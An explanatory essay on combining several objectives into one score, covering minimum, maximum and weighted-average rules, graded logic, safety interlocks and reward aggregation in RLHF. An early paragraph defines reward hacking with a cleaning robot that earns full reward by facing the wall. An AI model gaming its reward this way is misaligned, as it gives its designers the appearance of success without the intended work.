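# Combining Several Objectives: When All Must Be Met and When One Is Enough

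## Minimum, maximum and average: three ways to combine scores

Score aggregation combines several measures of success into one number. Designers of machine-learning systems need it because most training methods work to increase a single quantity, while designers nearly always want several things from a system. A walking robot, for example, should move quickly, stay upright and limit strain on its motors. The rule for combining the scores determines which behavior ranks highest when these aims conflict, so changing the rule can change the ranking even if every score stays the same.

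An *objective* is one thing the system should achieve or avoid, and its *score* measures how well a given behavior does on that objective alone. Raw scores come in different units, such as meters per second, joules or ratings from human judges, so a designer usually converts them to a common scale. *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) calls a converted score a *fulfillment*. It ranges from 0, where the objective fails completely, to 1, where the behavior meets it in full. A fulfillment of 0.5 means that the objective is half met, not that there is an even chance of meeting it. The *aggregate* is the single number that combines the scores, or the rule that computes that number.

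The other terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. A *policy* is the rule or trained model the system uses to choose its actions. The *reward* is the number it receives for acting, and training adjusts the policy to increase that number. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for every minute its camera sees no dirt can earn the maximum reward by facing the wall.

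The usual reward is a weighted sum. El Mabsout and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose builders carefully balanced the weights of seven terms, including speed, foot clearance, collision avoidance and low torque. They also cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning experts relied on trial and error to design rewards. Tuning the weights assumes that the terms should be added in the first place. The simplest alternatives are to take their minimum or maximum.

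### One choice, three answers

The minimum of a set of scores is the lowest score, and the maximum is the highest. The average is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores, and it always lies between the minimum and the maximum.

Suppose a delivery robot has two objectives, arriving on time and saving its battery, and a designer must choose among three candidate behaviors:

| Candidate | On time | Battery | Maximum | Minimum | Average |
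|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | **1.0** | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 | **0.6** |

A has the highest maximum score, B the highest minimum and C the highest average. The three rules differ in how much *compensation* they allow, or how far a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another.

The average lets a gain in one score make up for a loss in the other at a fixed rate. Moving from B to C lowers the battery score by 0.15 and raises the punctuality score by 0.35, so C wins. Weights change only the rate. If punctuality has weight *w* and battery has weight 1 − *w*, C wins for any *w* between 0.3 and 0.7, A wins above 0.7, and B wins below 0.3. B wins there because the battery counts for more, not because its scores are balanced, so a fourth candidate scoring 0.0 on punctuality and 1.0 on battery would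 easily beat it.

Under the minimum, a high score on one objective can't make up for a low score on another. C's extra punctuality doesn't help it, because its battery score is lower than B's. Under the maximum, one high score makes up for any other score, even a zero. That makes no sense for a delivery robot, since A arrives with a dead battery. But if the two columns measured separate ways of getting the same parcel to the same door, by van and by drone, A would be the sensible choice, because the van alone would get the parcel there.

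In *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey for the RAND Corporation, MacCrimmon (1968) compared the three methods on three fictitious weapon systems, X, Y and Z, each scored on six attributes on a roughly ten-point scale. Z had the highest minimum score, 5, compared with 3 for Y and 1 for X. X and Y tied for the highest maximum, with 10 each to Z's 9. Z also had the highest weighted average, 6.7, narrowly ahead of X at 6.5, while Y had 4.6.

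MacCrimmon objected that the maximum and minimum rules each ignore every score but one. Under the maximum, a system with a single 10 and otherwise 2s and 3s beats a system with 9s throughout. Under the minimum, a system that is outstanding in five respects and poor in the sixth loses to one that is average in all six. MacCrimmon thought the minimum would make sense as a general method only to someone who believed nature was out to get them, and wrote that such a person "deserves the outcomes he will receive." But MacCrimmon granted that the minimum suits a chain, where every link bears the load at once and all links do the same job.

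The average was also criticized. In MacCrimmon's numbers, a weapon with very high explosive yield and very low accuracy gets 2.05 points for those attributes, and a weapon with very high values of both gets 4.05. The second looks only about twice as good as the first, although a weapon that misses may destroy nothing. Adding the scores gives credit for yield whatever the accuracy. This example is hard to reconcile with the mockery of the minimum. Yield and accuracy do different jobs, but a very low value of either ruins the result, much as one weak link breaks a chain.

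### AND, OR and degrees in between

If scores can only be 0 or 1, the minimum of two scores is 1 exactly when both are 1, which is logical AND. The maximum is 1 when at least one of them is 1, which is logical OR. The average matches neither, because the average of a 1 and a 0 is 0.5, while AND gives 0 and OR gives 1.

The extension to scores between 0 and 1 comes from Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). A fuzzy set is a class to which things belong by degrees. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a membership of 0.2 for 10 and 0.95 for 100. If something belongs to two fuzzy sets to different degrees, the smaller is its degree of membership in both at once, and the larger is its degree of membership in at least one. Zadeh compared this to sieves. When two sieves are in series, the finer mesh determines what gets through, and when they are side by side, the coarser mesh does.

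Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, applied the idea to decisions by treating goals and constraints as fuzzy classes of options. As Janusz Kacprzyk writes their rule, an option is as good as its lowest score across all the goals and constraints, which is effectively a minimum over objectives.

El Mabsout and colleagues use the minimum for "conservative" composition, the maximum for "optimistic" composition, and a family of averages called power means for the range between them. These labels describe how a rule treats known scores, so a "conservative" rule doesn't allow for errors in the scores.

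### Which way the scores point

The match between minimum and conservative holds only if high scores are good. Many scores run the other way: harm, cost, error, risk. Consider a behavior with three harm scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, where 0 means harmless. Subtracting each from 1 gives safety scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The largest harm is 0.7, the smallest safety score is 0.3, and 0.7 = 1 − 0.3. This is no accident of the numbers chosen. For any harm scores *h* between 0 and 1,

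max(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ) = 1 − min(1 − *h*₁, …, 1 − *h*ₙ).

The relation is a version of De Morgan's laws, by which "neither A nor B" means the same as "not A, and not B." Zadeh proved it for two fuzzy sets by checking both possible cases, where the first degree is larger and where the second is.

A designer who penalizes a system for the largest of several harms is therefore using a maximum, and the rule is conservative. It scores the behavior by its worst aspect, just as a minimum over safety scores would. The dangerous mistake is to take a minimum over harm scores because it looks cautious. In this example that minimum is 0.1, so the rule ignores the harm of 0.7 and is as lenient as a maximum over safety scores. Anyone reading such a formula has to check whether high scores are good or bad before deciding whether the rule is strict or lenient.

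Minimizing the average harm, 0.33 here, gives the same result as maximizing the average safety, 0.67, so a designer who has only used weighted sums may never have needed to ask whether a score measures harm or safety. MacCrimmon's weapon systems show why the question matters when using the minimum. One of the six attributes was vulnerability, for which low is good, so MacCrimmon reversed its scale and Z's very low vulnerability counted as a 9. Without the reversal it would have counted as a 1, turning Z's best attribute into its worst. The system with the highest minimum would then have been Y instead of Z, although Y had high vulnerability and the poorest weighted average of the three.

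El Mabsout and colleagues define only an AND for fulfillments and use the same duality to build the OR from it. They subtract every score from 1, apply the AND, and subtract the result from 1. With the minimum as the AND, candidate C's scores of 0.85 and 0.35 become 0.15 and 0.65. The smaller is 0.15, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.85, the maximum of the original scores.

### Earlier versions in psychology and economics

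*Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) traces the distinction between conjunctive and disjunctive rules to the psychologist H. M. Johnson in 1935. Under a *conjunctive* rule an option is acceptable only if it satisfies every criterion, while under a *disjunctive* rule one criterion is enough. Standard examples are employers screening job applicants and banks screening mortgage applications. The literature calls both rules "noncompensatory" because neither lets the chooser trade a little of one quality for a little of another. But they differ in a way that matters for machine objectives, because a strength fully makes up for a weakness under the disjunctive rule and not at all under the conjunctive one.

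Robyn Dawes in the 1960s and Hillel Einhorn in 1970 used the conjunctive and disjunctive rules to model how people judge. Until then, researchers had usually assumed that people add up attributes, as in a weighted sum. Einhorn approximated the two rules with nonlinear formulas and found that they fit some decision data better than the sum did. However, Ogilvie (1978) reported in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* that linear models approximated human judgment well in a wide variety of situations and that evidence for nonlinear strategies was rare by comparison.

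A good fit to the data may not show which rule is right, though. Kohli and Jedidi took data on 569 patients with breast tumors and fitted rules of the form "malignant if at least *t* of seven cell characteristics look bad." Setting *t* to 7 gives the conjunctive rule and setting it to 1 gives the disjunctive rule. The rule with *t* = 2 fit best. An ordinary logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, fit about equally well. But for a cell sample with low values on two particular characteristics and high values on the other five, the regression gives a probability of cancer of 0.0016, while the counting rule gives one above one half. No patient in the data had such cells, so the data can't be used to tell which is right. This matters more for a machine that searches for high-scoring behavior than for a model of past diagnoses, because the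 search can end up in the unusual cases where the rules disagree.

In economics, the same three rules describe how individual efforts combine into a public good, which benefits a whole community no matter who provides it. In the standard theory, the total is the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain and any one of them can hold down the total. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, as when there is a single, overwhelmingly important prize that anyone's effort might win. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction also mentions intermediate rules, which rank the contributions by size and give the smaller ones more weight.

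Communities tend to provide too little of a public good because each member hopes to rely on the others' contributions. Hirshleifer showed that this shortfall shrinks considerably under the weakest-link rule, where anyone who contributes less can reduce their own benefit. It grows under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for somebody else to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on people who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed them for the sum, the minimum and the maximum.

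## Deciding whether every objective is needed or one is enough

In Hirshleifer's examples, the situation determines which rule applies. A chain needs every link, while a single prize needs only one winner. A list of machine objectives rarely makes the rule this clear. "Deliver by van," "deliver by drone" and "keep the parcel intact" look like the same kind of item, but either vehicle will do, and the parcel must arrive intact whichever is used.

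### Three questions, in order

An objective is *mandatory* if scoring zero on it makes the whole result worthless, however well the other objectives are met. A delivery robot, for example, might be scored on battery charge and punctuality. If its battery is dead, the robot is stranded at the customer's door even if it arrived on time, so battery charge is mandatory. A zero for punctuality may only mean that the parcel came an hour late, which the owner might accept in exchange for a well-charged robot. But if zero meant that the parcel never came, punctuality would be mandatory too. Describing in words what a zero means makes the decision easier. A designer grading medical advice, for instance, will find it easier to judge "names a lethal dose" than "accuracy: 0."

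An objective is *sufficient* if the others would no longer matter once it was fully met. Many objectives, including the robot's punctuality, are neither mandatory nor sufficient. A designer can reasonably trade these against each other, and a weighted average may work for them.

The two answers also provide a consistency check, because one objective can't be mandatory while another in the same group is sufficient. Suppose a designer calls an intact parcel mandatory and delivery by van sufficient, and the van delivers a crushed parcel. The intact score of 0 should make the result 0, but the van score of 1 should make it 1, and no formula can do both. The designer has put different kinds of things in one group and needs to separate them.

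*Do the objectives describe parts of one result, or alternative routes to it?* Parts call for a minimum-like rule and routes for a maximum-like rule. Van and drone are routes to delivery, while delivery and an intact parcel are parts of a good result, so the rule is

min(max(van, drone), intact).

A perfect delivery by van scores 1 under this rule, but a plain minimum of all three scores would give it 0 because the drone wasn't used. The crushed parcel scores 0, whereas a plain maximum would give it 1. Repeated attempts at one problem also count as routes, since one correct solution is enough.

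Engineers have run into the same difficulty when writing specifications. In SysML, a modeling language for engineered systems, a requirement counts as met only if all its sub-requirements are. In *SysML 1.1 RTF*, an issue list from OMG, the standards body behind the language, Tim Weilkiens raised the case of a requirement that different components could satisfy. Each component brings its own sub-requirements, and meeting one component's set should be enough. Weilkiens asked for an exclusive "or," which holds when exactly one alternative does. For machine objectives, the ordinary "or" is usually a better fit because meeting more than one alternative is rarely a failure.

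People may also disagree about the answers. Suppose three of five people consulted think that nothing could make up for leaking a customer's address. A designer could follow the majority, or could treat privacy as mandatory if even one person does, but either way the designer has chosen a rule for combining people's views. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining views can't replace the moral choice of how to combine them and only moves that choice elsewhere, often to where it is harder to see.

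### Graded logic

Dujmović, in *Graded Logic*, works out these questions as a system of adjustable formulas. It starts from two opposing properties. *Simultaneity* is the demand that all inputs be high together. *Substitutability* is another name for compensation. Each aggregate has some mixture of the two, and more of one means less of the other. Dujmović matches the mixtures to things a designer might say:

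| Requirement in words | Kind of input | Effect of an extreme score | Andness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Must have all" | Mandatory | A 0 forces the result to 0 | 0.75 to 1 |
| "Nice to have most" | Optional | None | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| "Nice to have some" | Optional | None | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| "Enough to have any" | Sufficient | A 1 forces the result to 1 | 0 to 0.25 |

*Andness* measures how close an aggregate is to the minimum. To compute it, let *V* be the aggregate's average output when every combination of scores between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For *n* objectives,

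andness = (*n* − (*n* + 1)*V*) / (*n* − 1).

Andness is the distance from the maximum's *V* down to the aggregate's *V*, divided by the distance from the maximum's *V* to the minimum's. With two objectives, this simplifies to 2 − 3*V*. The minimum then has *V* = 1/3 and andness 1, the average has *V* = 1/2 and andness 1/2, and the maximum has *V* = 2/3 and andness 0. These andness values are the same for any number of objectives, although *V* changes for the minimum and maximum. *Orness* is 1 minus andness.

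Some rules are stricter than the minimum. Multiplying two scores of 0.5 gives 0.25, and the product's *V* of 1/4 gives an andness of 1.25. The strictest rule, which Dujmović calls drastic conjunction, gives 1 if every score is 1 and 0 otherwise. For two objectives, its andness is 2.

Andness is an average over the whole range of scores, so a designer can't use it to determine which objectives are mandatory. A weighted average that puts 99% of the weight on punctuality still has an andness of exactly 1/2. The boundaries at 0.75 and 0.25 also don't hold for every formula. Dujmović builds a particular family of aggregates to switch at those points, which with the midpoint divide the scale into four equal parts, and lets the user move them. The geometric mean of two scores, the square root of their product, has an andness of only 2/3, but it is zero whenever either score is zero. The safer check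 is to set an objective's score to zero and see what the formula returns.

The average is midway between AND and OR, and Dujmović calls it logically neutral. But when El Mabsout and colleagues optimized two competing scores, the average behaved much like an OR, raising one score at the expense of the other. The average is neutral over all possible pairs of scores, but competition can make it impossible for both scores to be high.

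Real lists often mix mandatory and optional objectives, as the delivery robot's does. Graded logic handles this with a compound formula called partial absorption. One version averages the two scores and then takes the geometric mean of that average and the mandatory score:

√(battery × (battery + punctuality) / 2).

If the battery is at 0, the result is 0 no matter how punctual the robot is. If the battery is at 0.6, punctuality affects the result, which ranges from 0.42 for an extremely late delivery to 0.69 for a perfectly timed one.

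Dujmović presents graded logic as a model of how people reason, and holds that each of its basic functions occurs in everyday decisions. This is hard to reconcile with Ogilvie's report on linear models, but a designer doesn't have to settle the dispute. Even if people choosing a car mostly add up its good points, it can still be right to instruct a machine that a zero on a particular objective makes the whole result worthless.

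### Stopping and starting

Whether everyone must agree or one person is enough depends on the decision. For example, eCFR's *§ 1910.217 Mechanical power presses* sets US safety rules for presses with two-hand controls. If such a press needs more than one operator, each has a separate pair of push buttons. The press must not start unless all the operators apply their controls at once, but it must stop if any of them takes a hand off a button.

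With two operators there are four buttons. All four must be pressed to start the machine, and releasing any one stops it. By De Morgan's law again, these are the same rule, since "all four buttons are down" becomes false as soon as one comes up. If each button scores 1 when pressed and 0 when released, the minimum of the scores is the permission to run, and the maximum of the reversed scores is the command to stop. So whether the operators' controls form an AND or an OR depends on whether the output is the permission to run or the command to stop.

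Requiring every button to start the press, but only one released button to stop it, suits a machine that can crush a hand when it moves and is harmless when it stands still. Logic alone would equally allow the reverse, with any button starting the press and every hand having to come off before it stopped. Other provisions also make the press easier to stop than to start. Pressing the red stop control, even for a moment, overrides every other control. On two-hand, single-stroke controls installed since August 31, 1971, all the operators must release their buttons before an interrupted stroke can resume, so putting the missing hand back isn't enough.

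If any one operator could start the press, the person most confident that it was safe would decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The actual rule leaves the decision to the most cautious operator, which is a minor drawback as long as an unnecessary stop does little harm.

The EU's AI Act has a similar pair of rules for high-risk AI systems, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The people who oversee such a system must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The article doesn't require them to get a colleague's agreement first. But when a remote biometric identification system finds a match, nobody may act on it until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The dangerous start here is the action against the person identified. EU or national law can waive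 the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for this class of high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027.

### Alarms and all-clears

An alarm should sound if any sensor detects danger, but an all-clear requires every sensor to detect none, so using the same formula for both would get one of them badly wrong. If the highest danger score among three smoke sensors is 0.9, the alarm's score is 0.9 and the all-clear's is one minus that, or 0.1, just as safety is one minus harm.

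Sensors and valves also fail, either by doing nothing in an emergency or by acting when there is none. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, describes a pipeline with two safety valves, one after the other. In an emergency, only one valve needs to close, but to keep the pipeline running normally, both must stay open. The valves are therefore alternatives in an emergency and joint requirements in normal operation, and Ye draws a separate diagram for each case.

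Many systems use a rule between "any" and "all." If *M* of *N* sensors must detect danger to trigger a shutdown, then *M* false readings will trigger one too. Preventing a false shutdown therefore requires at least *N* − *M* + 1 sensors to stay free of false readings. In Ye's example, two of five sensors are enough to trigger a shutdown, so at least four must stay free of false readings to prevent a false one.

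In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a system that acts when *M* of its *N* sensors signal can tolerate *N* − *M* silent sensors and *M* − 1 sensors that give false readings. These add up to *N* − 1, so with a fixed number of sensors, more protection against silence means less against false alarms. With three sensors, the "any one" rule tolerates two silent sensors and no false readings, while a two-of-three rule tolerates one of each.

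The choice of rule can greatly change how often false shutdowns occur. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in ten years, a repair takes one day, and 5% of false alarms come from a cause that affects all the sensors at once. By Ye's formulas, three sensors produce a false shutdown about every three years under the "any one" rule and about every 190 years under the two-of-three rule. Nearly all the false shutdowns under the two-of-three rule come from the shared cause.

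False shutdowns interrupt production. Ye notes that frequent ones also undermine operators' trust, so that they may bypass the safety system, and that each unnecessary restart is another chance for human error. Sometimes the protective action is itself dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that goes off while someone is driving. Letting any one condition trigger the action is therefore cautious only if the action leads to a safe state.

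### Choosing under doubt

A designer may suspect that an objective is mandatory without being sure. If the formula treats it as valuable but not required, an optimizer may sacrifice it, as Armstrong warns in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. But requiring it needlessly makes the machine give up good behavior for nothing.

Let *q* be the probability that the objective is truly mandatory. The designer should require it when

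*q* × (loss from sacrificing it) > (1 − *q*) × (loss from enforcing it needlessly).

Equivalently, *q* must exceed the needless-enforcement loss divided by the sum of the two losses. If the loss is 100 for sacrificing a mandatory objective and 5 for needless enforcement, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. At *q* = 10%, the expected loss is 10 if the objective is optional and 4.5 if it is required, so the designer should require it. At *q* = 2%, the expected losses are 2 and 4.9, so the objective can stay optional.

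The loss is 100 only if the machine sacrifices an optional objective. If it does so one time in four, the expected loss falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 5/30, or about 17%. An optimizer that searches hard for high scores is more likely to find a sacrifice that raises its score, so the original figure may be more accurate for such a system.

The comparison favors the conservative default when a mistake would be severe or permanent and the requirement is easy to satisfy. The AI Act's two-person check seems to rest on similar reasoning, since a wrongful arrest does far more harm than the extra work of checking a photograph twice. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the check by the significant consequences of an incorrect match and adds that the check shouldn't be an unnecessary burden.

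The threshold is 50% when the two losses are equal, but it can be much higher. Suppose a program picks molecules for laboratory testing, and its designer must decide whether to reject every molecule that looks hard to dissolve. If solubility is mandatory, ignoring it wastes a test, at a loss of 5. If it isn't, enforcing it may throw away a good drug, at a loss of 100. The designer should then require solubility only if *q* is above 95%. The conservative default is wrong here because wasting a test is a much smaller loss than missing a good drug.

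The default also gets weaker as requirements are added. Suppose a designer makes twenty doubtful objectives mandatory, and each rules out only 5% of the useful behaviors. If they do so independently, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the useful behaviors remain. Each requirement might pass the test by itself, but the loss from enforcing all twenty needlessly can be much more than twenty times the loss from enforcing one if the remaining behaviors are poor or if none remain. The designer then has to compare whole sets of requirements, and may do better to enforce only the few with the highest *q* and the worst consequences.

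## Making scores comparable and choosing when to combine them

When every objective is needed, a minimum is a natural way to combine the scores. But unlike a sum, a minimum compares scores on different objectives directly. If a robot scores 0.6 for battery charge and 0.7 for punctuality, its combined score is 0.6, the battery score. That makes sense only if 0.6 for battery charge is worse than 0.7 for punctuality.

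### Levels and units

Suppose two behaviors have two scores each, *x* = (2, 3) and *y* = (3, 1). Then *x* ranks higher under both the minimum (2 to 1) and the sum (5 to 4). Adding 10 to every second score, which moves the zero of that scale, changes the scores to (2, 13) and (3, 11). *x* still ranks higher under the sum, by 15 to 14, because both totals rose by the same amount. But *y* now ranks higher under the minimum, by 3 to 2, because the second scores are too high to affect it. The maximum was 3 for both behaviors before the change, and now depends only on the second score.

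Scores can be added meaningfully only if their *units* are comparable, so that one more point is worth the same on every objective. Taking the minimum or maximum instead requires comparable *levels*, which means that objectives with the same score are equally well met.

Applying the same increasing function to every score can change which candidate has the higher average, but not which has the higher minimum. Suppose candidates A and B for the delivery robot score (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so their averages are equal. If the designer squares every score, A's average is higher, by 0.5 to 0.25. If the designer takes square roots, B's is higher, by 0.71 to 0.5. B has the higher minimum in every case, because the scores stay in the same order. A designer who can tell which objective is worse met, but not by how much, can therefore use a minimum but not an average.

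D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that these requirements nearly determine the rule. They studied how to combine the well-being of different people, but the mathematics is the same for objectives. They required that a rule compare two options using only the scores of those two, rank an option higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and not depend on which person has which score. If the ranking must also stay the same when each person's scores shift by a different constant, the only possible rule is to rank options by the sum of their scores.

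If instead the ranking must stay the same under any stretching applied equally to all the scales, and people who are indifferent among all the options must not affect it, two rules remain. *Leximin* ranks options by their worst score and breaks ties by the second worst, then the third, and so on. *Leximax* does the same from the best score down. A plain minimum fails only because it treats (1, 2) and (1, 3) as equal. D'Aspremont and Gevers rule out leximax by adding an axiom that simply excludes it. Comparable levels therefore allow both the strict rule, leximin, and the lenient one, leximax, so the designer still has to decide whether every objective is needed or one is enough.

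If the scores aren't comparable at all, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that the only way to combine them is dictatorship, in which one person's preferences settle every choice. For a machine, that would mean making every choice by a single objective.

### Rewards without a fixed zero

Language models are a case where levels are missing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers to a prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that earn high rewards. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* as

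σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 2 means about 88%.

Only the difference between the rewards appears in the formula, so adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes none of the predictions, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. The comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt and from one reward model to another. If (2, 3) and (3, 1) are the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards of two answers, the extra 10 could be such a constant. Which answer has the higher minimum would then depend on an arbitrary result of training.

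Adding scores is safer here, because a difference of 2 means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, whichever quality they are judging. But the size of the difference measures how much people agree, not how much the quality matters. If nearly everyone prefers the answer without a typo, the typo changes the reward a lot even if it is harmless.

Average scores can also differ between objectives in practice. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) reports that a reward model gave much higher average rewards to helpfulness examples than to harmlessness examples from the same dataset. Training on such rewards made a model more helpful but led it to neglect harmlessness.

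Wang and colleagues use a reference answer to set the missing zero point. They subtract the reference's reward from the reward of each answer to the same prompt, which cancels the unknown constant. A result of 0 then means the answer is as good as the reference, and σ turns the result into the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference. The method then adds the logarithms of these probabilities. For harmlessness, the references were variations on "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the model before RLHF and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of those answers' rewards as the reference reward.

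Zero therefore means "as harmless as a refusal" on one scale and "more helpful than about 85% of the earlier answers" on the other. In choosing the references, the designer judges whether those are equally good. The probabilities don't measure fulfillment either, because an answer that ties with an excellent reference has a probability of 0.5 even though it may meet the objective almost completely.

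Another remedy is to standardize the rewards. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a system that combines yes-or-no verdicts with continuous rewards. Before training, its developers run the starting model many times and record the mean and standard deviation of each reward. They use these fixed values to rescale the rewards, so that one with a large range doesn't outweigh the others.

Standardizing scores helps when they are summed, but it doesn't make their levels comparable. Suppose a starting model gives safe answers 99% of the time and correct answers 20% of the time. After standardization, a safe answer scores about 0.1 for safety and a correct answer scores 2 for correctness, although each fully meets its objective. Taking the maximum would count correctness as the far greater success.

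*ORPG* (2026) centers each objective's rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt before applying a common scale. Centering removes the unknown constant, but also any information about how good the group is overall. If every answer in the group is harmful, the least harmful one still gets a positive score.

Fulfillments avoid this problem because the designer defines what 0 and 1 mean. The scores must also stay between 0 and 1 when rewards are added up over time. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count less. If an objective scores at most 1 at each step, its discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. El Mabsout and colleagues multiply the total by 1 − γ to return it to the range from 0 to 1. With the same γ, an objective that scores 0.6 at every step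 has a total of 60 and a long-run fulfillment of 0.6.

The scaling only makes the ranges match. El Mabsout and colleagues warn that badly designed fulfillments will distort the priorities among objectives. A learned reward also has no natural maximum or minimum, but two reference answers can supply endpoints. If a poor answer with reward *r*₀ counts as 0 and a good one with reward *r*₁ counts as 1, any other answer scores (*r* − *r*₀)/(*r*₁ − *r*₀), cut off at 0 and 1. This cancels the reward's unknown constant and its unit, but the designer must still choose references that represent the same levels on every objective.

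### Equal weights, unequal pull

Even an equally weighted average can favor some criteria over others if their units differ. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. A judge model assesses whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no." The *reward gain* of a criterion is its average score when an answer meets it minus its average score when an answer doesn't. In an equally weighted average of *K* criteria, meeting a criterion with gain Δ raises the reward by Δ/*K* on average. Meeting a criterion with a gain of 30 thus raises the reward three times as much, on average, as meeting one with a gain of 10.

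The gains varied a great deal. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, they averaged 22 on the PointRubric dataset, with a standard deviation of about 9. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale each criterion's scores so that they averaged 0 when the criterion was unmet and 1 when it was met. The share of answer groups that the rewards ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, even though the rescaling should have helped.

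Rescaling changes errors by the same factor as gains. Suppose two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and the judge's scores for both are typically off by 3 points. After rescaling, both gains are 1, but the typical errors are 0.15 and 1.5. The second criterion now counts as much as the first, even though its typical error is larger than its gain.

Unequal gains can also help when the better answer meets the high-gain criteria, because they widen its lead. The raw scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer and 86.44% when it favored the worse one.

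Fan and colleagues got better results by clipping extreme scores. For each prompt, they split all the scores into a low and a high cluster, then raised any score below the low cluster's median to that median and lowered any score above the high cluster's median to that one. This increased the share of perfect rankings to 77.22%. With the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B, clipping increased the share from 36.99% to 42.12% on a harder dataset but lowered it slightly on PointRubric's test set, from 81.57% to 81.00%. Clipping also helped when the scores were used as rewards to train a model. Mistral-7B scored 43.32 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.83 after training on raw scores and 52.24 after training on clipped ones.

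On PointRubric's training set, changing the judge mattered more than clipping. The stronger judge's raw scores ranked 84.89% of groups perfectly. Weighting criteria by importance was less reliable. The benchmark's official weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings, because a criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

These results apply to averages. Fan and colleagues counted an answer as better if it met more criteria, so a correct ranking could put an answer that fails a mandatory criterion above one that meets it. The judge's average score for each unmet criterion also cancels when averages are compared, but it would affect a minimum. If the judge typically gives −30 for one unmet criterion and −5 for another, the minimum will treat the first as the worse failure, regardless of its importance.

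### Before or after averaging

Even when scores are comparable, it matters whether we combine them before or after averaging. Suppose a policy alternates between scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two objectives. Each objective averages 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. But the minimum is 0 every time, so the average of the minimums is 0. A policy that always scores (0.4, 0.4) gets 0.4 either way, so it ranks below the alternating policy if we average first and above it if we take the minimum first.

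The two methods always differ in the same direction, if they differ at all:

average of minimums ≤ minimum of averages,
average of maximums ≥ maximum of averages.

The lowest score at any moment is no higher than any objective's score at that moment, so its average over time is no higher than any objective's average, including the smallest. By the same reasoning, the average of the highest score is at least as high as every objective's average, including the largest. For a weighted sum, combining the scores before or after averaging gives the same result.

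The right method depends on whether success at one time can make up for failure at another. If an assistant's answers alternate between correct but unreadable and readable but wrong, none of them is good, so the average minimum of 0 is right. If a robot cleans the kitchen one day and the bathroom the next, the minimum of the averages, 0.5, is fairer. The same question arises for alternative routes. If the van works on odd days and the drone on even days, the parcel always arrives, so the average maximum of 1 is right. The maximum of the averages is only 0.5, which would wrongly rank this pair below a van and a drone that each score a steady 0.6.

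In reinforcement learning, there are three natural times to combine scores: at each step, at the end of each *episode* (one complete run of a task), or after averaging over many episodes. The minimum gives these results if each episode's score is an average over its steps:

| Policy | At each step | At the end of each episode | After averaging episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches objectives every step | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
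| Switches objectives every episode | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Steady (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An episode's total reward is its *return*, and *scalarizing* means combining several numbers into one. Scalarizing each episode's returns and then averaging the results gives *expected scalarized returns* (ESR). Averaging the returns across episodes and then scalarizing gives *scalarized expected returns* (SER). In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) call the method that scalarizes rewards at each step *returns of scalarized rewards* (RSR).

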